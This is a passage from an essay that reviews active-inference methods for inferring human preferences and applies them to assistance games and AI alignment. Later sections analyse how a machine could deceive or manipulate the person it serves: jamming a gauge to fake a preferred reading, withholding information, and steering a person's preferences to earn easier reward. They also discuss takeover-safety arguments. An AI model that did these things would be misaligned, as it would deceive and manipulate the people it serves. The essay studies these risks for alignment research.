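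Such checks are common. *As One and Many* describes them as tests of whether estimates are reliable, and notes that the modeler still chooses the family of models on theoretical grounds. *When Feedback Matters*, a study of memory for spoken and written words, simulated 81 combinations of two parameters and then estimated them again, with correlations of 0.964 and 0.958 between true and recovered values. These parameters belonged to the likelihood, the A component, so the result is little evidence of how well preferences can be recovered. A high correlation can also hide a bias. If a method halved every preference, its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true values but would be badly wrong about how much each person would give up for information.

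In the model in *Cognitive effort and active inference*, someone who puts a lot of effort into a demanding task may act like someone who puts little effort into an easy one. According to the paper, the analyst's prior over the parameters "enforces a unique solution", which is not always correct. In the maze, the answer is unique because the researchers fixed the person's model of the task and supplied a prior for the rest.

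### Measuring aversion in points

Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, fitted an active-inference model to the choices of 480 people on an approach-avoidance conflict task. Of these, 97 were healthy, 208 had depression or an anxiety disorder, and 175 had a substance use disorder, often with depression or anxiety as well. Ryan Smith, a member of the group, has applied this task and model to patients for several years.

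Participants moved a figure to one of nine positions on a runway. A sun at one end stood for a pleasant picture and sound, and a cloud at the other for an unpleasant pair, such as a violent image with screaming. Each step toward one end raised the chance of its outcome by 10 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. In 36 of the 60 trials, the cloud also came with two, four or six points, so participants had to weigh the points against the picture. The points were not worth money.

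The researchers estimated two numbers for each person. "Emotion conflict" measures aversion to the unpleasant outcome in points, so someone with a score of 4 needs at least four points to make up for that outcome. "Decision uncertainty" serves as inverse choice precision and is higher in people who choose inconsistently.

| | Healthy | Depression or anxiety | Substance use disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
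| Aversion, first visit | 3.53 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Aversion, a year later | 3.75 | 2.90 | 1.75 |
| Decision uncertainty, first visit | 3.96 | 4.14 | 5.26 |
| Decision uncertainty, a year later | 3.22 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

Aversion differed clearly between the groups at both visits. Decision uncertainty differed only slightly at the first visit and not significantly at the second, when 287 people returned. In 72% to 77% of trials at the first visit, depending on the group, people chose the position that the model rated most probable.

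Mehta and colleagues then added an earlier sample of 478 people and trained classifiers to distinguish substance use disorders from depression and anxiety. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, was above 0.688, compared with 0.5 for guessing. That is too low for diagnosis but suggests that the estimates carry information about individual people. *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict* argues that a task must give stable results when repeated before researchers can use it to measure treatment effects.

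The estimates are unique because the model sets the value of each point to one unit of log preference. Participants always know the type of trial and where the figure stands, so they have nothing to learn, and the model treats the picture as a chance outcome of the position. Expected free energy therefore reduces to the goal term, and the simulated person behaves like a noisy reward maximizer. Without the fixed unit, the scale of preferences would trade off against choice precision, as it usually does.

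Someone who cares half as much about points as the model assumes, but dislikes the pictures as much as others do, will therefore appear to dislike them twice as much. The low scores in the substance use group could mean that they minded the pictures less or that they cared more about the points. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the patients value, though a clinician who only wants to sort them into groups can ignore it.

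### Treating what an expert sees as what the expert wants

All the fits so far need a model of how the person plans. Shin and colleagues avoid this by learning the preferred distribution directly from an expert's observations. Their algorithm trains a neural network on pairs of successive observations until it can predict what the expert will see next, and uses this prediction as the learner's preferred distribution. The learner's reward at each step is the log preference plus the information term:

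$$R_t = \log \tilde{P}(o_{t+1} \mid o_t) + \log \frac{Q(s_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1})}{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The log preference is high when the learner sees what the expert would have seen. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximize the sum.

The preference depends on the present observation, which helps when the route to a goal leads away from it. In the mountain-car problem, a fixed preference for the summit gives no useful guidance at the start. Shin and colleagues tested this problem and two other standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, using 5,000 pairs of observations and averaging over 50 runs. On the mountain car, agents with a fixed preference for the goal learned very little, while those that had learned the expert's preferences succeeded. The information term made no significant difference, though it seemed to slow early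 learning in the pole-balancing task.

Shin and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function that explains the expert's behavior with as few other assumptions as possible. Their method did better on both the mountain car and the cart, and needed far fewer episodes. The comparison was not entirely even, because the older algorithm had to divide the continuous states into a grid. Behavioral cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions, did about as well as their method on the mountain car and better on the cart. So the tests don't show that learning preferences is worth the extra effort when copying is possible.

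Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed, meaning that it has no unique solution. Shin and colleagues say their approach avoids this problem. It assumes that the expert prefers whatever usually happens next. Suppose an archer aims for the center of the target, but a crosswind carries 60% of her arrows to the left. The algorithm gives a miss to the left a preferred probability of 0.6, so a learner practicing indoors would try to miss on that side. An observer made the same mistake about the man with insomnia by taking his usual nights for his preferred ones. The assumption does little harm in the three control tasks, because the experts were trained programs that succeeded and the learner worked in the same environment.

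### What a driver wants and what a driver expects

*An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) estimates drivers' preferences and their model of the road together, because an observer doesn't know what each driver on a motorway believes about the car in front. In a laboratory task, participants receive instructions, so a researcher can reasonably assume that they know how the task works.

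The data are 1,254 drone recordings of one car following another on a 175-meter stretch of highway in China, each lasting 14 seconds on average. The simulated driver observes the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed, and how quickly that car is growing in its field of view. It uses these observations to infer which of 20 hidden states it is in, then accelerates or brakes to minimize expected free energy over up to three seconds.

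Wei and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone cannot identify all of this. A driver who stays close to the car ahead may like a small gap, or may prefer a large one and believe that the gap is about to widen. To choose between such explanations, they add a prior that favors drivers with an accurate model of the road. Leaving aside a small penalty on noisy observations, they maximize

$$\sum_t \Big[\log P(a_t \mid b_t, \theta) + \lambda \log P(o_t \mid o_{1:t-1}, a_{1:t-1}, \theta)\Big]$$

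where $b_t$ is the driver's belief about the hidden state. The left-hand term measures how well the model predicts the driver's actions, and the other how well the driver's supposed beliefs predict the traffic. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The prior over preferences is flat.

Suppose the two explanations of the small gap predict the driver's actions equally well. Over 100 observations, the driver who likes small gaps assigns the observed traffic a geometric mean probability of 0.5 per step, and the overoptimistic driver assigns it 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 1, the value Wei and colleagues chose, the score favors the driver with accurate beliefs by about five billion to one. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the odds are only 1.25 to one. Both figures depend only on how well each driver predicts the traffic, not on the driver's actions. If the real driver was too optimistic, the score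 would still favor the wrong explanation by the same odds, and a driver in danger would be mistaken for one who was content to be there.

The fitted model predicted drivers' next moves in the lanes used for fitting better than a standard rule-based model and two neural networks trained to imitate drivers. In new lanes, it did better than the rule-based model and about as well as the networks. When each model drove in simulation, the simpler network stayed closest to the human drivers' positions, and the active-inference model came second in both sets of lanes.

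The model's estimated preferences were easy to interpret. The most preferred state was a gap of about 18 meters, the same speed as the car ahead, and no growth in that car's apparent size. The researchers pooled data from all the drivers, so these preferences may not describe any individual driver. They suggest that differences between drivers caused some of the model's more uncertain predictions.

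Wei and colleagues also made good use of the separation between preferences and beliefs. In one simulated run, the simulated driver began to brake but then failed to predict the crash, because the recordings contained no crashes. They kept the preferred distribution and replaced the driver's beliefs with a simple physical model that assumed the car ahead would hold its speed. This version avoided every crash in the same scenarios, though more of its paths strayed far from those of the human drivers. The result supports their diagnosis that the beliefs were at fault, but it does not confirm the estimated preferences, because many drivers with different preferences would also want to avoid crashing.

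*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) extends this kind of driver model with measures of how pleasant and how intense a driver's feelings are, and reports that these measures agree with earlier findings from similar situations. Physical signs of emotion might eventually help separate preferences from beliefs. A driver who expected the gap to widen should become alarmed when it doesn't, while one who likes small gaps should stay calm.

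### How far to trust the person's beliefs

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) applied the same accuracy prior to agents that maximize reward. They tested different values of $\lambda$ on a 5×5 grid where an expert walks from one corner to the opposite one. They wrote the reward as the logarithm of a target probability, which is 1 for the goal square, and used 100 demonstrations to estimate both the reward and the expert's beliefs about moving. They compared this with a two-stage method that first estimated how the grid works, then kept that estimate fixed while inferring the reward.

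| Method | Target probability of the goal square | Of the goal and the two squares next to it |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Every method found the right goal. With a $\lambda$ of 0.001, though, the estimated expert often believed in diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal, that the grid did not allow. The fit therefore attributed the expert's route partly to false optimism about where a step would lead. A larger $\lambda$ reduced these errors, but Wei and colleagues say that the prior reduces the ambiguity between high reward and false optimism only "to some extent".

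A large $\lambda$ also affects the beliefs inferred about places the expert never went. The data barely constrain these beliefs, and the fit produces ones under which the learner would do badly. This makes the learner cautious about unfamiliar places, which is the robustness in the paper's title. These beliefs are less convincing as a description of the expert, because someone who never visits a part of town may have no reason to go there.

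Wei and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated robots that run and hop, using ten expert demonstrations for each robot. The algorithms beat the competing ones in six of nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. They clearly lost in the remaining one, where the data covered little of the expert's behavior. These scores measure how well the learner moves, and it could move well without having identified the expert's reward. The experts were also programs, and Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

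### Joint inference outside active inference

Other researchers had tried to infer beliefs and desires together without active inference. Wei and colleagues relate their approach to Bayesian theory of mind, and cite a 2011 paper by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. In Bayesian theory of mind, an observer considers combinations of beliefs and desires, works out how a sensible person with each combination would act, and applies Bayes' rule.

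For example, a woman walks past an open bakery to look around a corner where a market stall sometimes stands. The stall is not there, so she walks back and buys bread at the bakery. Suppose an observer considers four equally likely explanations: she prefers either the stall or the bakery, and she either doesn't know whether the stall is there or knows that it isn't. If she prefers the stall and doesn't know whether it is there, the detour has a probability of 0.8. In the other three cases it has a probability of 0.1, since she may have had some other reason to walk that way. After seeing the detour, the observer should assign an 82% probability to her preferring the stall, even though she bought her bread at the bakery.

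The observer's estimate depends on what they count as sensible behavior. Someone who minimizes expected free energy might look around the corner out of curiosity, even if she preferred the bakery. If curiosity raises an unsure woman's probability of taking the detour to 0.4 when she prefers the bakery, the observer's probability that she prefers the stall falls to 64%. An observer who ignores curiosity will therefore overestimate how strongly the detour indicates a preference for the stall, and exaggerating curiosity has the opposite effect.

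Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine published a method in 2018 for inferring what people believe about the effects of their actions. As Wei and colleagues describe it, a neural network scores each action in each situation, and the method penalizes scores that differ from the immediate reward plus the value of the situation the person thinks will follow. The method therefore doesn't need to solve the person's planning problem again for every candidate belief, but Wei and colleagues note that it is hard to apply to continuous actions such as steering.

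An observer can infer beliefs from this kind of consistency most easily when the goal is known. A novice sailor may push the tiller to the left to turn left, although this makes the boat turn right. If an instructor has told the sailor to head for a red buoy, an observer can work out the mistaken belief from how the sailor moves the tiller. Later, when the sailor is free to choose a course, the observer can use that belief to tell where the sailor is trying to go, as long as the sailor still holds it.

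## An assistance game with an active-inference person

An observer who has worked out where the sailor wants to go must still decide whether to take the tiller. Methods for estimating preferences give, at best, a probability for each of several things the person might want, and they don't cover this decision. An assistance game models a machine that must act on these probabilities while it is still learning what the person wants.

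### What the machine does not know

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the list

$$\big\langle S,\ \{A^H, A^M\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \delta \big\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^M$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the machine. $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^M)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The parameter $\theta \in \Theta$ represents what the person wants, and the reward $R(s, a^H, a^M; \theta)$ depends on it. $P_0$ is the joint distribution of the first state and $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the discount factor.

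The game begins with a random draw from $P_0$. Both players know this distribution, but only the person sees $\theta$, which stays the same from then on. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Their policies are optimal if together they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^M_t; \theta)\Big]$$

In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. A machine that expects people to behave this way learns only that $\theta$ is below one half, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes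 one of each and the machine interprets this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on what the machine makes.

Finding the best pair of policies is very hard in most cooperative games where players know different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is easier here, because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. One can solve the game as a POMDP for a single decision maker, with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states. The game also always has an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about $\theta$.

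### Putting a preferred distribution in place of the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not consider an active-inference person. The results below are derived from their definition and the definition of expected free energy.

Let each $\theta$ stand for a different preferred distribution $\tilde{P}_\theta$. Because the person sees the state, the state is also their observation, and the reward can be the expected log preference for the next one:

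$$R(s, a^H, a^M; \theta) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^M)\,\log \tilde{P}_\theta(s')$$

This is the goal term for one step with its sign reversed. It depends only on the state, the two actions and $\theta$, so this is still an assistance game and the theorem still applies. The person's habits and choice precision affect their actions, and therefore what the machine can learn from those actions, but not which outcomes count as good.

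The whole expected free energy does not fit the definition. Let $b$ be the person's belief before an observation and $Q_b(o)$ their forecast of it. When the observation reveals the state, the average payoff for the step is

$$\sum_o Q_b(o)\,\big[\log \tilde{P}_\theta(o) - \log Q_b(o)\big]$$

As in the choice between certain tea and a lottery, a drink is worth less to someone who was certain of getting it. Suppose the preferred distribution is 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. A cup of coffee contributes 0 if the person had given coffee a probability of 0.2, but −1.609 if they had watched the machine grind the beans and were certain of getting coffee. The payoff therefore depends on the person's beliefs as well as the state and the actions, so the state of the game has to include $b$.

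This can undo the simplification. If the person makes observations that the machine doesn't see, both $b$ and $\theta$ are private, and the proof no longer applies. If all observations are shared, and the machine knows the person's initial beliefs and how they update them, it can compute $b$. The problem can then still be reduced to a single-agent one, but with a much larger set of states.

The person's belief also covers what the machine will do, so a machine that serves the whole score may need to act at random. Even if it knows for certain that $\tilde{P}(\text{tea})$ is 0.8, always making tea has an average payoff of −0.223, while making tea with probability 0.8 has an average payoff of 0, as long as the person can't tell in advance which drink is coming. In the original game, the machine never needs to act at random, because expected reward is an average over its actions and an average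 can't exceed its largest member.

### Tea every morning or most mornings

Usually the machine won't know which of these payoffs to serve. A woman has taken tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and a machine will now make her drink before she comes downstairs. It considers two explanations. On one, she always wants tea, the reward gap between the drinks is 1.386, and the coffee mornings are mistakes. On the other, she wants variety, in the sense that her preferred distribution is itself a target and she likes not knowing which drink she will get. (A habit would be a further possibility.)

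| | Cost of tea every morning | Cost of tea with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Her coffee mornings are mistakes | 0 | 0.277 |
| She wants variety | 0.223 | 0 |

The figure of 0.277 is a fifth of the reward gap, and 0.223 is $\log(1/0.8)$. If $p$ is the probability that the coffee mornings are mistakes, tea every morning is better than the mixture when $0.277\,p > 0.223\,(1-p)$, that is, when $p > 0.446$. At even odds, the expected losses are 0.112 for tea every morning and 0.139 for the mixture, so the machine should make tea.

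It could do better still by choosing some other probability $q$ of making tea. The expected cost is then

$$p\,(1-q)\,1.386 + (1-p)\,D_{KL}\big[(q,\,1-q)\,\|\,(0.8,\,0.2)\big]$$

and it is lowest when the odds of tea, $q/(1-q)$, equal $4^{1/(1-p)}$. At even odds between the explanations, this gives 16 to 1, or tea on about 94% of mornings, with an expected cost of 0.081. Tea every single morning is the best choice only if the machine is certain that she never wants coffee.

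All of this assumes that a unit of lost reward under one explanation matters as much as a unit of divergence under the other. Both are differences between log probabilities, so they are easy to add, but they may not be equally bad for her. The size of the reward gap is also unknown, because the record determines only the product of that gap and her choice precision.

| Choice precision, if the coffee mornings are mistakes | Reward gap | Tea every morning is better if $p$ is above |
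|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The machine might instead rescale each explanation so that coffee every morning, the worst of the three simple policies under both, has a loss of 1. The threshold is then 0.41 whatever her precision. But the rescaling is a convention for treating the two explanations evenly, and the machine could not learn whether it is the right one however many mornings it observed her. Economists face the same problem when they compare how much two people want something.

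Asking her avoids much of this. At even odds, an answer would save an average of 0.112 units a morning compared with always making tea, or about 41 units over a year, so even a tiresome question is worth asking. She also has a reason to help the machine learn. If she only ever wants tea and can avoid mistakes by being careful, she should take tea every day while it is learning. If she knows it is watching and still takes coffee on a fifth of mornings, that is some evidence that she likes the mixture.

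### Satisfying someone by changing what they see

In the original game, the machine gains nothing by misleading the person, because both see the true state and the reward depends on it. But active inference usually defines preferences over observations, and a machine can produce a preferred observation without producing the state the person infers from it.

A man keeps a gauge in his cellar and prefers it to read "dry". The machine can run a dehumidifier, which gives an 80% chance of a dry cellar and leaves the gauge accurate. It can also leave the cellar alone and jam the needle at "dry", either openly or while letting the man believe the dehumidifier is running. The table gives the score of each option (lower is better).

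| | Goal term, $\tilde{P}(\text{dry}) = 0.9$ | Whole score, 0.9 | Goal term, 0.95 | Whole score, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the dehumidifier | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.640 | 0.140 |
| Jam the needle openly | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Jam the needle secretly | 0.105 | −0.118 | 0.051 | −0.172 |

A machine that optimizes only the goal term jams the needle. The information term gives some protection, because a man who knows the needle is stuck learns nothing from it. This is enough to make the dehumidifier the better option with the milder preference, but not when the preferred probability is above about 0.92, so the man who cares most about a dry cellar is the least protected. If the machine jams the needle secretly, the information term no longer protects him, because he thinks he learns something each time he reads the gauge, and a score computed from his beliefs counts this as information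 gained.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask when a machine that shares a person's reward would hide information from that person. In their version of the game, each player may see only part of the state. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who didn't know the state could produce the second by scrambling the first.

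If the machine has no information that the person lacks, it never needs to interfere. In one example, the machine tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the program is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a record, the person should not run the experiment. If the machine switches on a log that records failures as well as successes, the expected reward rises from 0 to 0.5.

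Interference can help when the machine has information it cannot communicate. Suppose a person sees a list of software versions, and only the machine has information about which ones will work. Its best action is to hide the others. Each deletion removes information from the list, but a person who knows the machine's rule can infer that the remaining versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that such deletions would be unnecessary if the machine could send the person unlimited messages without penalty, though they note that real messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

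Their other two cases depend on how the person chooses. In one, the person always picks the better option, so their choice between two similar computers does not reveal how much they care about the difference between two very different ones. The machine may therefore disguise one of the similar computers to find out. In the other, the person sometimes makes mistakes, and makes more of them when little is at stake. They choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the better setting's exact value, while a short summary only identifies which setting is better. With a precision of 1, the person earns an average of 3.86 after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, because the summary makes every decision look like a choice between 4 and 0. An active-inference person with limited choice precision makes the same kind of mistakes,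 so this reason for withholding information applies to them too.

In all of these cases, the machine interferes to achieve something else, such as a working program. In the cellar, the false reading is itself the goal. Emmons and colleagues' definition does not cover the cellar case, because jamming the needle raises the immediate reward and an accurate reading would not. Preferences over observations thus give the machine a fourth reason to interfere, beyond the three that Emmons and colleagues identify.

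The natural reply is to define the man's preferences over hidden states, so that he wants a dry cellar rather than a dry reading. The machine then gains nothing by jamming the needle, provided it uses its own forecast of the cellar. If it used the man's forecast, secretly jamming the needle would still satisfy him, because he would believe the cellar was dry.

The machine's objective must also leave out ambiguity, which the score still includes when preferences are over states. A gauge that is wrong 10% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.325, while a jammed needle has none, because its reading is the same in every state. A machine that optimized the whole score would still jam the needle after drying the cellar.

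Some preferences are about the observation itself rather than something behind it. The woman at breakfast presumably cares about how the tea tastes, and a perfect imitation might suit her just as well. The machine has to find out which kind of preference a person has. If the man could easily move the needle himself but keeps emptying buckets, he probably wants a dry cellar. When people have no way to deceive themselves, the machine can't use this test and would have to ask.

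### Preferences that follow what the machine serves

The original game also keeps $\theta$ fixed. If the woman learns her preferences by counting what she observes, as the agents on the frozen lake did, the machine changes them every time it makes a drink. Suppose she starts with counts of 8 for tea and 2 for coffee. After twenty mornings of tea the counts are 28 and 2, and $\tilde{P}(\text{tea})$ has risen from 0.80 to 0.93. If she originally wanted variety, the penalty for serving tea with certainty has fallen from 0.223 to 0.069. A machine's wrong guess that she wanted tea every morning would therefore look nearly right if it were checked now. Twenty mornings of coffee would instead have lowered $\tilde{P}(\text{tea})$ to 0.27.

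Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a model for this situation, a Markov decision process in which $\theta$ changes along with the state, according to a transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$. They take $\theta$ to be the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, which suits an active-inference person. With counting, $\theta$ is the pair of counts, and the transition adds 1 to the count for the drink the machine serves.

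The model leaves open which $\theta$ we should use to judge the result. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every $\theta$ the person could come to have. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates seeing them at −100, but once he believes them he rates seeing more at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

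The same thing happens more slowly with the tea drinker. Suppose tea is available on exactly 70% of mornings and coffee on all of them. The machine can serve tea whenever it is available, or coffee every day. If the machine scores each drink by her preferences on that morning, using only the goal term, the total costs are as follows.

| Mornings | Tea when available | Coffee every morning |
|---|---|---|
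| 10 | 6.69 | 9.04 |
| 20 | 13.08 | 13.08 |
| 30 | 19.36 | 15.74 |

Over ten mornings the machine should serve tea, but over thirty it does better to serve coffee until she comes to like it, because someone who prefers coffee is easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for problems with two possible reward functions, where the person cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Shortening the plan does not always prevent harmful influence, since some of it, such as clickbait, earns reward immediately and hurts the person only later.

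Scoring by some other version of the person changes the answer. Over the thirty mornings, the totals are these:

| Whose preferences count | Tea when available | Coffee every morning |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | 19.2 | 48.3 |
| Hers on each morning | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| Hers at the end | 18.4 | 6.7 |

Her preferences at the end favor coffee most strongly, because by then she no longer minds the mornings when she disliked it. Carroll and colleagues argue that common ways of training language models on human feedback resemble this objective, since people judge a response after it may already have persuaded them.

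Her initial preferences also have problems, although they look safer. If the machine arrives after a winter when the shops had only coffee, it will keep serving a taste that the shortage produced. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A machine that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he hates it.

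They compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each. The most cautious one requires the machine's plan to be at least as good as doing nothing under every $\theta$ the person could reach. The woman could come to prefer either drink, so any change in how often she gets tea would be worse for one of her possible future selves. Under this rule, the machine may carry the cup upstairs but may not influence which drink is in it.

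How much this matters for people depends on how easily their preferences change, which the counting rule probably exaggerates. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Under the counting rule, too, a more certain initial preference changes less. With starting counts of 80 and 20 instead of 8 and 2, twenty teas raise $\tilde{P}(\text{tea})$ only to 0.83. But the evidence is about options people choose for themselves, while the rule counts whatever the machine gives them.

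Kanwal and Tran also stress that measuring a preference can alter it. This would be a problem if we used the lottery experiment described earlier to settle the tea question, because it needs about 180 choices. A woman who learned by counting would drink 180 cups during the experiment, and these would far outweigh the ten her preference was based on.

They propose treating alignment as governing how preferences change. One of their conditions is that people should endorse the changes on reflection. After twenty coffees, the woman might sincerely endorse the change in her preferences. To rule that out, the condition would need to specify when she reflects and how much she knows about what the machine did.

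An adviser may be able to change a person's choice without helping them. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) models a student choosing between degrees in computer science and medicine. Medicine is worth 80 to the student for its salary and 10 for its difficulty, while computer science is worth 50 and 20. The student weights the two features by how much attention each gets, and learns these weights by keeping a count for each feature. With equal weights, medicine wins by 45 to 35. If both counts start at 5 and the adviser adds 1 to difficulty's count each time they mention it, eleven mentions are enough for the average weights to favor computer science. The student's values for each feature and beliefs about the degrees have not changed, so a machine that checked only those would find no sign of influence.

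### Equilibria between free-energy minimizers

In these examples the machine plans and the person mostly reacts. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) instead treats every player as an agent that minimizes its own free energy. A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can lower its free energy by changing policy while the others keep theirs.

Hyland's thesis gives the details. Each player $i$ has a utility function $U_i$ over whole histories of the game and a preferred distribution proportional to $\exp(\beta_i U_i)$. Their objective adds the expected surprise under this distribution to the divergence of their policy from a habitual one. In a game with a single move, the equilibrium condition is

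$$\pi_i(a) \propto \pi^0_i(a)\,\exp\big[\beta_i\,u_i(a)\big]$$

where $\pi^0_i$ is the habit and $u_i(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, given what the others do. As every $\beta_i$ grows without limit, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain expected utility by changing policy alone. Hyland proves that single-move games always have a free-energy equilibrium, but leaves open whether longer games with hidden states do.

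Unlike expected free energy, this objective scores an action only by its average utility, so an uncertain outcome earns no bonus. A tea drinker who follows it may take tea on 80% of mornings, but like any noisy reward maximizer she would usually choose certain tea over the 80/20 lottery. A machine that modeled her this way would never account for the possibility that she might want variety. Two models from the same family can therefore fit the same record of her choices but lead the machine to serve her differently.

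The equilibrium analysis also assumes that every player knows the others' utility functions. An assistance game is about how a machine should help a person whose utility function it doesn't know, so the two frameworks address different problems. Hyland lists relaxing this assumption as further work.

An equilibrium can be poor even when both players want the same thing and know it. Suppose the woman starts either tea or coffee while the machine simultaneously lays out a teapot or a coffee pot. Both receive 2 if they match on tea, 1 if they match on coffee and 0 otherwise, and neither has a habit. If $\beta$ is 1 for both, there is one equilibrium, in which each chooses tea about 80% of the time and they earn an average of 1.33. If $\beta$ is 5, there is an equilibrium in which they nearly always match on tea, but also one in which each chooses coffee more than 99% of the time. In the coffee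 equilibrium, neither can do better by changing alone, yet they earn only about 0.98 on average, less than the pair with a $\beta$ of 1, who make more mistakes.

Hyland and colleagues contrast such equilibria with policies that minimize the players' free energy jointly. When the players' interests differ, the gap between the two can have much worse consequences than the wrong hot drink. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that interactions may settle into equilibria where a few agents control the rest to their detriment. The assistance game avoids bad equilibria by definition, because its solution is the best pair of policies. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this pair is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned $\theta$. A woman with a new machine in her kitchen has had no chance to coordinate with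 it in advance.

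## Proposals that draw conclusions for AI alignment

In the assistance game, the person was an active-inference agent, while the machine could use any method that served her. Other authors apply active inference to the machine itself and ask whether a machine whose goals were predictions would be easier to align with human values.

### Predicting people and behaving like them

Some developers will ignore any rule that they should build only machines with good values. Ratoff (2021), in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?*, argues that the machine's architecture could protect us even then. He expects any generally intelligent machine to use predictive processing, because it may be the only design that works, the easiest one, or the one developers choose. He argues that such a machine would come to value humanity and avoid harmful acts, whatever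 motives it started with.

A critic reconstructs the argument in five steps.

1. A predictive-processing machine learns and acts by reducing prediction error.
2. The human conduct it would learn from is mostly moral, and shows nobody taking over the world.
3. So the machine would not try to take over the world either.
4. So a superintelligent machine of this kind would probably be safe.
5. The first superintelligent machine will probably be of this kind, because the brain seems to be.

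The critic largely accepts the first four steps but rejects the last. A machine that only tries to act as people have acted is an imitator, and the argument would apply to any imitator, whether or not it used predictive processing. Such a machine would be about as safe and as useful as an average person. People want a superintelligent machine because it could do what they can't, so they would give it a goal of its own.

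Predictive processing does not prevent this. Suppose the machine predicts a value $m$, observes $o$ and acts to reduce $(o-m)^2$. It imitates people if it estimates $m$ from what they do, but if a developer fixes $m$ at some desired state, the machine uses the same procedure to pursue that state, whether good or bad. A developer can also turn any reward function into a preferred distribution in the discrete model.

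This seems to me a serious problem for Ratoff's claim that the machine's initial motives don't matter. Because a fixed prediction resists evidence, a machine with a harmful one could observe decent people for years without changing it. The developers Ratoff worries about would only have to make one such prediction fixed. If all the machine's predictions changed with evidence, it might come to behave decently, but then it could not pursue anything its surroundings didn't already supply.

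Even a machine that imitates people may be less safe than their record suggests. Suppose one clerk in 100 knows a colleague's password, and one in 1,000 of those clerks uses it to steal, so the record shows one thief per 100,000 clerks. A machine with access to every password is in the position of the clerks who know one, and an accurate prediction of what a person would do in that position gives theft a probability of one in 1,000. If the machine samples its actions from this prediction, it will commit about 1,000 thefts in a million opportunities, but if it always takes the most probable action, it will never steal. Similarly, very few people have ever had the means to take over the world, so the fact that nobody has done it is weak evidence about what people with the means would do.

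*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) adds the condition that an agent in the relevant sense must carry out its thinking directly in its own physical dynamics, so that its software is lost if the machine it runs on is destroyed. A digital simulation of a brain would not meet this condition. The condition may matter for whether a machine is a moral agent. But a simulation that made the same decisions as a real agent would do the same good or harm, so people living alongside it would still need to know what it was trying to achieve.

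### A mind with several motives

Kulveit's essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* uses the same theory to argue that alignment is harder than it looks. The person who expects to fail was one example of beliefs and motives mixing. In Kulveit's account, many subsystems each track a variable, such as hunger or social status, and signal an error when it departs from a desirable value. These subsystems are connected to the world only through layers of models that also contain ordinary beliefs. Someone who wants status needs a model of what other people admire, so a change in that model changes what that person pursues.

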